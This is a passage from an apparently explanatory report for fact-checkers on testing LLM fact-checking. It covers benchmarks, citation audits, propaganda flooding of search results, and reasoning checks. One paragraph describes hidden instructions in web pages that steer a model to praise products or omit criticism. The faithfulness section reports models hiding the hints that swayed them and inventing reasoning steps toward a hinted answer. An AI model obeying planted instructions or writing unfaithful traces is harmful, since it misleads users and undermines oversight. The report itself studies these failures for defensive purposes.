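Quelle and Bovet also tested GPT-3.5, but not GPT-4, on claims in 14 languages, using a simpler scale of four labels. They gave the model each non-English claim twice, once in the original language and once in a Google translation into English. Without search, the model had a higher F1 on the translations for 12 of the 13 non-English languages. For Telugu, F1 rose from 0.27 to 0.67. The exception was Thai, for which they had only 69 claims.

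Search closed some of these gaps but not others. With search, GPT-3.5's accuracy on claims in the original Telugu rose from 27% to 84%, slightly above its accuracy on the English translations. On Tamil claims, it reached only 55% in the original, compared with 81% in English. The Hebrew results show why one measure is not enough. With search, accuracy was higher on the original claims than on the translations (86% against 74%), but F1 was far lower (0.34 against 0.64). A model can produce that pattern by doing well on the most common label and badly on the rest.

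These figures don't show which languages are harder for the model. Without search, GPT-3.5 did better on Turkish and Indonesian claims than on English ones, probably because fact-checkers in different countries choose different material. Some concentrate on viral hoaxes, which are often easy to dismiss, and others on local politics. The study's comparison of the same claim in two languages avoids this problem and is more useful.

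None of the 14 languages was an indigenous African language, so the test has no bearing on the complaint by some of Wolfe and Mitra's interviewees that the tools worked poorly in those languages. Translating first also means someone has to check the translation, and the scores don't reflect that extra work.

### Fifteen models and 6,000 claims

The test that Stanford's Cyber Policy Center summarised covered more models and a finer set of conditions. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, the newest from March 2025, on PolitiFact claims from 2007 to October 2024. The main comparison uses the same 6,137 claims for every model. Each model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels or answer "not enough information".

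Every model was tested under two conditions. In the first, it received only the claim and the speaker's name, although models with built-in web search could also search the web. In the second, it also received the three, six or nine summaries closest to the claim, which software selected from a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles. The table gives macro F1 for six of the models, and the last column shows scores with six summaries. The web-search scores for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini come from separate search versions of those models.

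| Model | Alone | With web search | With the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | not tested | 0.89 |
| o1 | 0.38 | not tested | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | not tested | 0.38 |

On their own, the models performed poorly. GPT-4o matched PolitiFact's label 27% of the time. A program that answered "false" to every claim would have matched 31%, because PolitiFact rated 1,931 of the claims false. The comparison is slightly unfair because some of GPT-4o's misses may have been answers of "not enough information" rather than wrong verdicts, but nobody could rely on verdicts from a model used this way.

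Reasoning models, which write a trace before they answer, did not consistently beat comparable standard models. Where they did, the average gain was only 0.06. OpenAI's o1 did best, at 0.38, while the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly worse than the standard version. This would make sense if the models mostly lacked facts, since longer reasoning does not supply missing information such as the contents of a senator's budget amendment.

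Web search greatly improved the scores of OpenAI's models but made no difference for Google's, which almost never gave a link. GPT-4o's score nearly tripled. But 46% of its answers with search linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim, so much of the improvement probably came from finding the published verdict. Quelle and Bovet blocked PolitiFact's pages and found that search did not help GPT-4 choose the exact label more often. The two experiments used different models and search tools, so the contrast is only suggestive.

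### A database that contained the answers

DeVerna and colleagues recommend curated databases as the most dependable foundation for automated checking, and the scores in the last column of the table look promising. The best standard model reached 0.90, and GPT-4o's search version reached 0.92 when it also had the database. The figures are sound, but they measure something narrower than most readers will assume.

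Each summary in the database ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets. The database included the article on the claim being tested, and the software ranked that article's summary in the top six for 98% of claims. A model could therefore usually get the right answer by identifying that summary and copying its verdict, so the test measures how well a system finds an existing fact-check.

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited by the information they can reach rather than by how they reason about it. Their experiment supports the point about access, but it can't show that the models reasoned well, because a model that couldn't weigh evidence could have scored highly by copying the supplied answers. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, scored only 0.38 even with those answers. GPT-4o's search version, the best overall, identified only 64% of "pants on fire" claims, and it probably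 labelled many of the others "false".

Testing a model's judgement requires evidence that doesn't reveal the verdict. Existing tests either gave away the answer or left out evidence that a system would need, so Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Recon, Answer, Verify*, built a set of 2,982 PolitiFact claims. They edited the evidence by hand to remove any analysis written after the claim and other hints of the rating.

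When a claim has been checked before, a fact-checker wants to find the existing check. The 0.90 result is encouraging for a team that wants to search its own archive, or for a chatbot restricted to verdicts that editors have approved. Real use will be harder than the test, because the software searched with the claim as PolitiFact had recorded it, whereas a newsroom may receive a half-remembered paraphrase in a voice message. A search also cannot find a verdict on a claim that nobody has checked, such as the one-in-six figure when it first appeared.

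### Guessing when the evidence is missing

A useful assistant would decline to give a verdict when it lacks evidence. Kalai and colleagues showed that most tests reward guessing, and the models in the PolitiFact test seldom declined. In the tests with the database, DeVerna and colleagues told each model to answer "not enough information" if none of the summaries was relevant. The models usually gave that answer for fewer than one claim in ten. When they did abstain, the right summary was often available, and when it was missing, they often gave a verdict anyway.

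The models did badly when the search had failed, which is when abstention matters most. Overall accuracy hides this almost completely. The software found the right summary for 97% of claims, averaged over the settings, so a model that never abstained would have made the correct choice about abstaining 97% of the time. This measure is rough, because a model might know the answer without the summary or work it out from a related one.

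How a test scores "I don't know" can change which of two assistants ranks higher. Suppose one answers all 100 claims, getting 80 right and 20 wrong, and another answers only 70, getting 66 right and four wrong. Plain accuracy counts abstentions as wrong, so the first scores 80% and the second 66%. An editor might well prefer the second, because an abstention leaves the claim to a person who would have checked it anyway, while a confident error may get past that person. Macro F1 penalizes abstentions slightly less than accuracy does, because a wrong label lowers recall for the correct label and precision for the one the model chose, while an abstention lowers only recall.

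### Claims less than a day old

Fact-checkers had settled the PolitiFact claims long before the models were tested on them. Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026), in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, tested their program, RealTiCheck, under conditions closer to fact-checkers' daily work. They hired seven professional fact-checkers to assess 174 claims over six days, none more than 24 hours old, and compared the results with the program's.

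*AI szuka dowodów dla dziennikarzy. Jak wypadła w teście?* (2026), an article on the Polish fact-checking site Sprawdzam To, describes how an AI program searches for evidence for journalists. The program writes five questions about a claim, some meant to find evidence against it. It takes the top ten search results for each question, splits the articles into short passages and assesses whether the passages support the claim. It then labels the claim "supported" or "not supported" by the available sources. Deepak Kumar, one of the developers, stresses that the program does not call anything true or false.

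Passages may disagree, so the program needs a rule for combining them. Arya and colleagues use a threshold, the proportion of the evidence that must support a claim before the program calls it supported. Three supporting passages out of eight (37.5%) would be enough at a threshold of 25% but not at 75%. Raising the threshold makes each "supported" verdict more trustworthy, but the program misses more claims that do have support. At 75%, fact-checkers agreed with 88% of the program's "supported" verdicts. The 25% threshold gave a better balance of precision and recall, with an F1 of 0.83 for "supported" verdicts.

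The right threshold depends on which error the team most wants to avoid. Arya and colleagues suggest high precision for routine work and high recall for high-stakes events. High recall suits a newsroom that needs to confirm as many true reports as possible during an event such as a flood. A team looking for false rumours during the same event would want high precision, because a low threshold lets more unsupported claims pass as supported, and nobody checks them again.

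The "not supported" verdicts were much less reliable. Sprawdzam To reports that, at one setting, the fact-checkers disagreed with about seven in ten of them but agreed with 84% of the "supported" ones. A journalist who read "not supported" as "false" would usually have been wrong. Some evidence may have been on sites that the program didn't search. The program can also wrongly label a claim "supported", for example by accepting an article that proves a protest took place as evidence of how many people attended.

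If those two percentages cover all 174 claims, the fact-checkers found support for about 70% of the claims that the program rejected and 84% of those it accepted, so the share for the whole set is between 70% and 84%. A program that answered "supported" every time would then have an F1 between 0.82 and 0.91, and RealTiCheck's 0.83 is near the bottom of that range. Its 88% precision at the higher threshold is more impressive, because a program that always answered "supported" would reach 84% at most.

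This problem extends well beyond RealTiCheck. Situational Intelligence's *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) summarizes research criticizing evaluations for leaving out simple baselines like this one. It adds that developers tend to build a system around a single test, and that such a system cannot be trusted to work in other subject areas.

The university said in its publicity that RealTiCheck agreed with fact-checkers 87% of the time. Sprawdzam To could not find out how the university had calculated this figure. The paper reports an F1 score of 0.87, but F1 is not a rate of agreement, and the score covers only the 127 claims on which two fact-checkers had agreed from the start.

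### When fact-checkers disagree

The two fact-checkers disagreed on the other 47 claims, or 27% of the total, and a third person decided. These disagreements limit what a program's score against the final verdicts can show. If the third person always sided with one of the first two, then the other was overruled in each of those 47 cases, and a single fact-checker matched the final verdict on about 86% of all 174 claims on average. A program that did as well would be performing at the level of one professional, and a higher score might only reflect luck in the disputed cases.

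Established outlets seem to agree with each other far more often. Lenz, a company that sells claim-checking software, cites a 2023 study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that matched 749 claims checked by both PolitiFact and Snopes. The ratings were consistent for 521 claims (69.6%). After allowing for minor differences between the rating scales, the researchers found only one pair of ratings that conflicted.

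These findings are compatible. Outlets choose claims they think they can settle, can spend days on them, and can read earlier fact-checks of the same claim. The professionals in the RealTiCheck study had to judge new claims on whatever evidence existed that day. It is also much easier to agree on a broad conclusion than on a precise label, which PolitiFact decides by a vote of three editors.

Very high scores on exact labels are therefore suspect. The search version of GPT-4o, with the database, matched PolitiFact's rating on 92% of claims, while Snopes matched it on 69.6%. The comparison is loose because Snopes uses a different scale and the two figures cover different claims. But when a model agrees with PolitiFact far more closely than another professional outlet does, it has probably had access to PolitiFact's ratings.

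Some tests exclude claims that annotators disagree about. *AVeriTeC* (2023), a widely used collection of real claims with evidence from the web, left out any claim whose label its annotators could not agree on after two rounds. It also dropped claims that needed evidence from behind a paywall or from pictures and video. These exclusions make the test cleaner but remove many of the cases that take up fact-checkers' time, so a system's score will tend to overstate how well it would do on their actual work.

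Some of the remaining errors are not clearly the model's fault. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024), which describes a program built on GPT-4o for a competition using these claims, reports that the program's mistakes often involved noisy data or an ambiguous original fact-check. The final score doesn't show this, so a team would need to read the disputed cases to learn whether the model misunderstood the evidence or gave a defensible answer that differed from the label.

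### Models released since these tests

The scores for individual labels and languages come from 2023 models, and the PolitiFact results for reasoning, web search and abstention come from models no newer than March 2025. These numbers are too old to guide a choice between the models on sale in December 2026. The finding about reasoning is especially likely to be out of date because it comes from some of the earliest reasoning models. The language gaps may also have narrowed, but results from GPT-3.5 cannot show by how much or for which languages.

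The more recent evidence reported so far is more limited. Full Fact gave no error rate for its 2026 trial, and Caulfield's 82 overnight checks have not been independently scored. Kalai and colleagues tested guessing in leading 2025 models with short factual questions, which are much simpler than disputed political claims.

If new models score higher on the old tests, the cause could be better judgement or memorised answers. PolitiFact's archive is public, and a model trained in 2026 may have learned many of its verdicts. Lenz makes the same point about AVeriTeC, which has been available since 2023 and is probably in current models' training data. Testing a model on claims made after its training ended avoids this problem, provided that the test also keeps the model from finding a published fact-check. This was the strength of RealTiCheck's design, but its 174 English-language claims and American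 sources are a narrow basis for conclusions about other countries.

Even if a model's average accuracy were reliably known, a newsroom that replaced it with an equally accurate model could face errors on different claims. Lenz cites a 2026 comparison by Yang and Wang in which leading models of similar accuracy gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions in two demanding exam-style tests. Those tests were not fact-checks, but the same could easily happen with verdicts. Editors who had learned where the old model tended to fail would then have to start again.

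## Checking the sources behind an answer

An editor has to judge each answer from the evidence for it, because an average score doesn't show whether a particular answer is right. An assistant with a search tool usually supplies this evidence as a list of links. The links make an answer look well researched, even when some of them are broken or open pages that don't contain the reported fact.

### Five questions for each citation

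A checker can ask these questions in order. A citation that fails either of the first two is no use as evidence, so the checker can stop there.

1. Does the page exist? An invented address can look entirely plausible, so the checker has to open the link. According to EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, three popular assistants made up links, some of them to the websites of the broadcasters running the test. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers would think it had removed articles without explanation.
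2. Does the page say what the model reports? The checker should find the passage and compare the number, place, date and speaker. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, describe a case from AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. The overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages contained that advice.
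3. Is it the primary source? The checker should follow the trail back to the document, dataset, recording or person that the fact came from. In the EBU study, Gemini cited a Wikipedia page, which credited "some media outlets" and pointed to a *Le Monde* article behind a paywall. Anyone without a subscription had to stop there.
4. Is it independent of the other sources? Two pages are independent only if their authors learned the fact separately. Fifty newspapers that print the same news agency report count as one source.
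5. Was it current at the date of the claim? A statistic has two dates, the day it describes and the day it came out. The checker needs the latest figure that was available when the speaker made the claim. The party's totals behind the one-in-six claim, for example, were a year old when Gregor Poynton posted the video.

The checker should also save copies of each page and the model's answer, because both can change. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, stopped producing AI summaries for several questions after journalists told the company that the summaries were wrong.

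### Three links to one fake video

In July 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on false stories spread by foreign states. One question was whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after receiving medical treatment there. Meta AI replied that the claim came from a 2025 report in the magazine *Le Point*. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) explains that the magazine never ran such a report. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that impersonated the magazine.

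Suppose an assistant supported the same claim with three links. The pages below are invented, but the fake video existed.

| Link | Does it open and contain the claim? | Where did its author get the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| A news site with an unfamiliar name | Yes | "French media", with no link |
| A Russian state news agency | Yes | *Le Point*, with a still from the video |
| A blog about migration | Yes | The unfamiliar news site |

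All three links pass the first two questions. On the third, the checker finds that the blog relied on the news site, which used the same wording and unusual number as the state agency. The agency's picture leads to the video. The checker looks for the video on *Le Point*'s website and official channels, does not find it, and asks the magazine, which confirms that it is fake. All three links therefore depend on the same fake video.

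The checker can now say that *Le Point* did not report the story and that nobody has produced evidence for it, but still cannot say that the soldiers went home. The next step is therefore to ask the French authorities for figures. Meta AI's answer did include a warning that it could not find official confirmation of more than 20,000 illegal stays, but not until the sixth paragraph.

Software can easily miss that several pages share an origin. A program that counts how many passages support a claim, as RealTiCheck does, could count three pages with the same origin as three separate pieces of support. Lawfare describes how fringe websites repeat a false story's distinctive terms until AI systems that summarise those sites reinforce the story. Repeated phrases, identical mistakes and the same cropped picture are signs that apparently separate pages have a common source.

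### How often citations fail

Four audits give a rough idea of how often citations are unreliable. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. The *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) published the results as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. For the EBU study, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated assistants' answers to questions about the news. The other two audits, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) and a study by Agnoli and colleagues, compared statements in Google's overviews with the pages cited for them.

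| Audit | When tested | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJR | February 2025 | 1,600 queries to eight search tools | More than 60% of answers were wrong |
| EBU | May and June 2025 | 2,709 answers from four assistants | 31% had significant sourcing problems |
| Xu and colleagues | March and April 2026 | 98,020 claims in AI Overviews | 11% lacked support in the cited pages |
| Agnoli and colleagues | September 2026 | 12,175 cited statements in AI Overviews on health | About 43% lacked support in the cited pages |

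The Tow Center's task of tracing excerpts to their source articles should have been easy, because an ordinary Google search for each excerpt returned the original among the first three results. But ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles and signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers. For Grok 3, 154 of 200 citations led to error pages. Several tools cited copies on sites such as Yahoo News instead of the originals, and licensing deals between publishers and AI companies did not guarantee better results. However, tracing an excerpt differs from answering a question, and the tools tested are now nearly two years old.

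Gemini accounted for much of the sourcing trouble in the EBU study, with significant problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Each question included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and Gemini often named the broadcaster without linking to it. The Finnish broadcaster Yle complained of "ceremonial citations", references that create an impression of research but don't support the statement. The broadcasters are not neutral judges, since assistants compete with them for readers, but they also reported improvement. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37% between two rounds.

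The two studies of Google's overviews are more recent, but their results are far apart. The difference in subject does not explain the gap, because Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages supported almost 95% of claims about health. The questions probably explain some of it. Xu and colleagues used popular searches, mostly about sport or entertainment and usually only a few words long, while Agnoli and colleagues used health questions that averaged 44 words and often included a patient's circumstances. The measurements also differ. Xu and colleagues could not read cited social media posts, and if those posts supported every claim they could have, the failure rate would be about 5%. Agnoli and colleagues corrected for a classifier that was stricter than people, which left a wide margin of error, from about 31% to 55%.

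Even the lower rate matters to anyone who relies on a whole answer. Overviews contained about 13 claims on average, and 58% of the overviews that Xu and colleagues could check had at least one claim without proper support.

Both studies also found that some shortcuts do not work. Xu and colleagues found little connection between the quality of a source and whether the overview reported it correctly, so checkers still need to read the page even when the publisher is respected. Agnoli and colleagues had a model grade the overviews against criteria written by doctors. Overviews whose citations supported more of their statements were no more accurate, and those without any citations scored about as well as the rest. This may be because the model writes an answer first and looks for matching links afterwards. An unsupported statement may therefore be true, but the checker has to find evidence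 for it elsewhere.

Software can help decide which citations to read first. Agnoli and colleagues compared their classifier with human coders on 100 statements. The classifier accepted 54, of which the coders rejected three, and flagged 46, of which the coders accepted 16. A checker who read only the flagged citations would have saved about half the work and missed three bad ones. This approach might be reasonable for background research, but every citation that supports a published verdict needs a human reader.

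AI Overviews are quick summaries for the general public. A stronger model with more time to search might cite its sources better, but neither study tested one.

### Which sources models choose

DeVerna and colleagues also examined the links that models gave when they checked PolitiFact claims. The two search versions of GPT-4o included at least one link in 59% to 72% of their answers, depending on the model and whether it also had the database of PolitiFact summaries. The Gemini 2.0 models included links in only 14 of about 24,500 answers. A checker who receives a verdict without links has to do the research again.

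The GPT-4o models mostly cited fact-checking sites, followed by news organisations and government websites. DeVerna and colleagues rated the sites' reliability with NewsGuard's scores, which run from 0 to 100. They rated political leaning by who had shared the sites on Twitter, from −1 for a site shared only by Democrats to +1 for one shared only by Republicans. The models tended to cite reliable sites that leaned left. The most common combination was a reliability score of 100 and a leaning of −0.3, which are PolitiFact's scores, but the tendency remained when the researchers removed PolitiFact.

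DeVerna and colleagues offer two explanations for the leftward lean. The model or its search tool may favour left-leaning sites. Alternatively, the more accurate sources available may also tend to lean left, so a model that selects reliable sites would select more left-leaning ones. The study cannot separate the two explanations, and it measures the leaning of a site's audience, which is weak evidence of a slant in any particular article. A checker can still guard against the first possibility by looking for the other side's best evidence, starting with whatever the speaker's own office relies on.

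A source's political ties can also be hard to see. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports on a NewsGuard audit in which seven chatbots gave 168 answers about American elections. Of these, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site that looked like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard sells labels meant to solve this problem, so it has an interest in the result. But the checker can look up, at no cost, who owns and funds an unfamiliar site before quoting it.

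Elections seem to be a weak area for chatbots more generally. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36% of four leading chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error.

### How evidence becomes polluted

People who want models to repeat a falsehood can publish large numbers of pages for them to find. The best-known example is Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network of about 150 websites. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites only republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Critics call the tactic "LLM grooming" because the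 articles may enter models' training text as well as their search results.

NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of their answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) concluded that the fear of grooming was exaggerated. They put 13 questions to four chatbots, several times and from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim and 8% linked to a Pravda site, usually while warning that the claim was disputed or unverified. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for using obscure questions and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim in order to flag it. NewsGuard's audits deliberately include leading questions and requests from people who want to spread falsehoods. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends this as covering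 the full range of users, but the 33% figure therefore does not describe what an ordinary reader would see.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to *data voids*, topics on which reliable sources have published little. The Pravda links appeared almost entirely in answers to narrow questions about details that the mainstream press had not covered. This is reassuring for the general public, who seldom ask such questions, but much less so for fact-checkers, who ask them as part of their work. The study was also small, and all the answers were collected on one day in April 2025.

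Someone could exploit a data void by finding a poorly covered topic and filling the gap with misleading pages. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) constructed 56 such cases to measure the effect on models' answers. Flooding the web with articles on a well-reported war may achieve little, but a few pages about an obscure food supplement may be all that a search finds.

The newest comparison suggests that good chatbots handle foreign propaganda better than a page of search results does. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They did not challenge the falsehood at all in 12 of 180 answers (7%), while for 18 of 120 searches (15%), the only relevant results on the first page repeated it. The AI summaries above the search results did worse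 than either. Google objected that the questions were "rare", which is a fair point about ordinary users but not about fact-checkers.

Websites can also pollute the available sources without meaning to. One site may use a model to write an article that contains a hallucination, and another site's model may then find the article and cite it. The false statement now appears to have two sources, and each further copy makes it easier to find. Asking whether the sources are independent is the best protection, because tracing the statement back never leads to a primary document or a person with first-hand knowledge. None of the audits described above measured how common this is.

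Web pages can also contain hidden instructions, which visitors do not see but the software passes to the model with the rest of the page. The model may follow them as if they came from the user, for example by praising a product or leaving out a criticism. Fact-checkers will catch some of these cases if they open the page and compare it with the model's report. A team can limit the damage by not letting a model that reads the web publish, send messages or change files.

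### The open web or a curated collection

Teams can avoid much of this by limiting the model to a collection of documents that people have chosen in advance. A mass-produced site cannot appear in the results unless somebody adds it, and the links are likely to work. Curation also greatly improves accuracy when the collection contains the answer. But DeVerna and colleagues point out that a large collection is hard to build, because it has to cover many subjects, stay up to date and deal with evidence that conflicts or is incomplete.

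The collection will also leave things out. Mike Caulfield told NPR about cases in which a chatbot searching the open web found the only existing debunking of a conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish. An English-language archive would not have included it. Official documents also have gaps. When the Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked Gemini how long Vladimir Putin had been president, it relied on two Kremlin pages and one from a Russian embassy. These primary sources did not mention the constitutional changes that had allowed Putin to stay in office. A collection of government press releases, like the one Factly used, has the same weakness.

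Whoever builds the collection of approved sources has to separate reporting from satire, opinion and readers' comments, rather than approve whole websites. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted one of the broadcaster's own comedy segments as if it were news.

Those choices give the curator considerable influence over the verdicts. Selecting sites by reliability score alone might reproduce the leftward lean that DeVerna and colleagues found, but adding sites for political balance might require accepting less reliable ones. No selection method is neutral, but a team can publish its list with a reason for each source and let outsiders propose changes.

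Some fact-checkers avoid the problem by not using models for evidence. Dierickx, Lindén and Dang-Nguyen report in *Part of the problem and part of the solution* that this is the rule in Denmark, while Finnish fact-checkers have experimented with Perplexity but doubt its reliability. A less drastic option is to search the curated collection first and the open web second, and to label each result so that the checker knows which links to examine most closely.

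### When no good source exists yet

In the first hours after an event, a curated collection will contain nothing about it, and the open web will contain a lot of rumour. In the EBU study, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. NewsGuard (2025) found false information in 28% of 330 answers from 11 chatbots in June 2025. The chatbots most often repeated the false claim that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown into Iran during Iran's war with Israel.

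More recent results do not establish how well current models handle breaking news. The stories in NPR's test were up to seven months old, which had left time for reliable reporting to appear. DeVerna and colleagues warn that models may do worse on new claims.

A model may also treat a lack of coverage as a denial. Perplexity found nothing about Musk's supposed Nazi salute on the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB and concluded that, according to GPB, he had not made one. An assistant should instead report where and when it searched and that it found no reliable source. It can still save time by collecting early posts, putting them in order and suggesting who might have first-hand knowledge. A person then has to call the hospital, airline or ministry involved and attach a time and a source to any published figure.

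Publishing what the team has established so far may help later searches. Abu-Fadel reports on research by Morgan Wack and colleagues in which models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76% of those none had addressed. Part of the difference may arise because fact-checkers choose stories that other journalists also cover. But if the first fact-check is wrong, models may repeat its mistake until somebody corrects it.

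## Checking the model's reasoning

An answer can cite real, relevant pages and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. After checking the links, a fact-checker has to examine the argument that leads from the evidence to the verdict. The checker should ask separately whether the verdict is right, whether the stated argument supports it, and whether the model used that argument to reach it, because the answers can differ.

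### How each part can fail alone

A political party claimed that one in six Scots are stuck on a waiting list. Full Fact found the claim unreliable because the party had counted waits instead of people. The table shows three invented answers about this claim, each with one fault.

| What the model does | Is the verdict right? | Does the argument support it? | Did the argument produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
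| Finds an official page with a misprinted estimate of 900,000 people and calls the claim true | No | Yes | Yes |
| Calls the figure unreliable because Scotland publishes no waiting-list statistics, which is wrong | Yes | No | Yes |
| Repeats Full Fact's verdict from its training text, then writes a sound argument about double counting | Yes | Yes | No |

A checker can consult the evidence to see whether the verdict is right, and read the argument closely to see whether it supports the verdict. But reading can't show what produced the verdict. The text in the last row would look the same if the model had really worked out the double counting. To find out, the checker has to run an experiment, such as changing the evidence and seeing whether the verdict changes too.

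Sometimes a model's verdict contradicts its reasoning. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) lists claims that the model labeled "supported" in the verdict field even though it concluded in its reasoning that the evidence refuted them. A team that copied only the labels into a spreadsheet would record the opposite of that conclusion.

A correct answer is also poor evidence that the steps before it are correct. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained small models on school mathematics, where software can verify every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid reasoning trace. Models trained on traces from unrelated problems never wrote a valid trace but still solved 82% of problems like those in their training. These models were very small by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about commercial assistants.

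A model can give the same label as a fact-checker even when its reasoning does not support that label. Quelle and Bovet present one of their model's answers as a success because its label matched PolitiFact's. In April 2016 Donald Trump claimed that Ted Cruz was "mathematically out of winning the race" for the Republican nomination, and PolitiFact and the model both rated the claim "mostly true". PolitiFact calculated that Cruz needed at least 678 more delegates and that the remaining primaries offered only 674, although a few dozen uncommitted delegates could still have joined him. The model did not do this calculation. Its explanation was that Trump had not yet reached the 1,237 delegates needed to win, so Cruz "was not mathematically eliminated", which is an argument for rating the claim false.

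### Two wrong verdicts, step by step

Quelle and Bovet also published extracts from two failures. In one, the model checked a statement Congressman Paul Ryan made in September 2014: "Miller Brewing is not a U.S. company any more. Neither is Anheuser-Busch." The model searched for "Miller Brewing current ownership and headquarters" and found real pages, including a Wikipedia entry that described an American brewery in Milwaukee. It answered "false", saying both were "still U.S. companies, although their ownership has changed". PolitiFact rated the claim true because both parent companies were overseas.

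The model went wrong in interpreting "U.S. company". Its output mentioned the change of ownership but didn't address whether that settled the question. A checker would have asked what Ryan was talking about. He was answering a question about inversions, in which an American company moves its legal home abroad, usually to pay less tax. In that context, the parent company's location is what matters. The prompt didn't mention the conversation, so the model would have had to search for it.

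A checker would also have asked who owned each brewer on the day Ryan spoke. The model instead searched for "current" ownership, and several of its results described events between 2016 and 2023. The published extract shows no search for Anheuser-Busch's owner.

The other failure concerns Trump's claim that the Obama administration gave Iran "$400 million in ransom payment cash". The model searched for the payment and then, sensibly, for its purpose. It found reports that a plane had delivered the cash on the day Iran released four American prisoners, and that the administration called the money part of a settlement. The model answered "half true" on the grounds that people disagreed about the word "ransom" and might define it differently. PolitiFact rated the claim "mostly false".

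Here the model found the right question but did not pursue it. It treated a dispute over the word "ransom" as if someone had confirmed half the claim. A checker would have asked what makes a payment a ransom, and in particular whether the United States owed Iran the money anyway. The search results included a *Time* article about that debt, but the model saw only a preview and did not mention it in its answer. PolitiFact asked experts, who said the payment did not amount to a ransom, although the Americans had held back the cash until the prisoners were on their way home, which looked like a trade.

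This mistake is less clear-cut than the one about the breweries. An editor who gave more weight to the apparent trade could defend "half true", but would have to explain why, and the model did not.

Each verdict depends on the meaning of one word, "company" in one and "ransom" in the other, but neither answer defines its word. A checker can check for this kind of mistake quickly by underlining the word that decides the case and looking for the model's definition of it.

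### Whether a trace shows what swayed the answer

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a stated explanation reflects what determined the model's answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls a trace faithful if it identifies all the factors that mattered and correctly describes how they led to the answer, even if it doesn't record every calculation inside the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates faithfulness from *plausibility* (how sensible an explanation looks to a reader) and *utility* (whether it helps the reader). A trace can be highly plausible without being faithful.

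Researchers usually measure the faithfulness of a model's reasoning trace by asking the model a question, then asking again with a hint that points to a different answer from the one it gave. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful trace should mention it.

Turpin and colleagues published an early version of this test in 2023. As Barez and colleagues recount, Turpin's team ordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, and the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern.

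Later models that write long traces disclose more but still omit much. According to Barez and colleagues, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, mentioned hints in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of hint and found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned them 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. In another experiment, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The trace looked like a normal derivation, but the model's internal activity showed that it had started from 4 and invented intermediate values to reach it.

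In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) applied the six-hint design to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of the six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted wrong answer. The traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, and the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not clearly more faithful.

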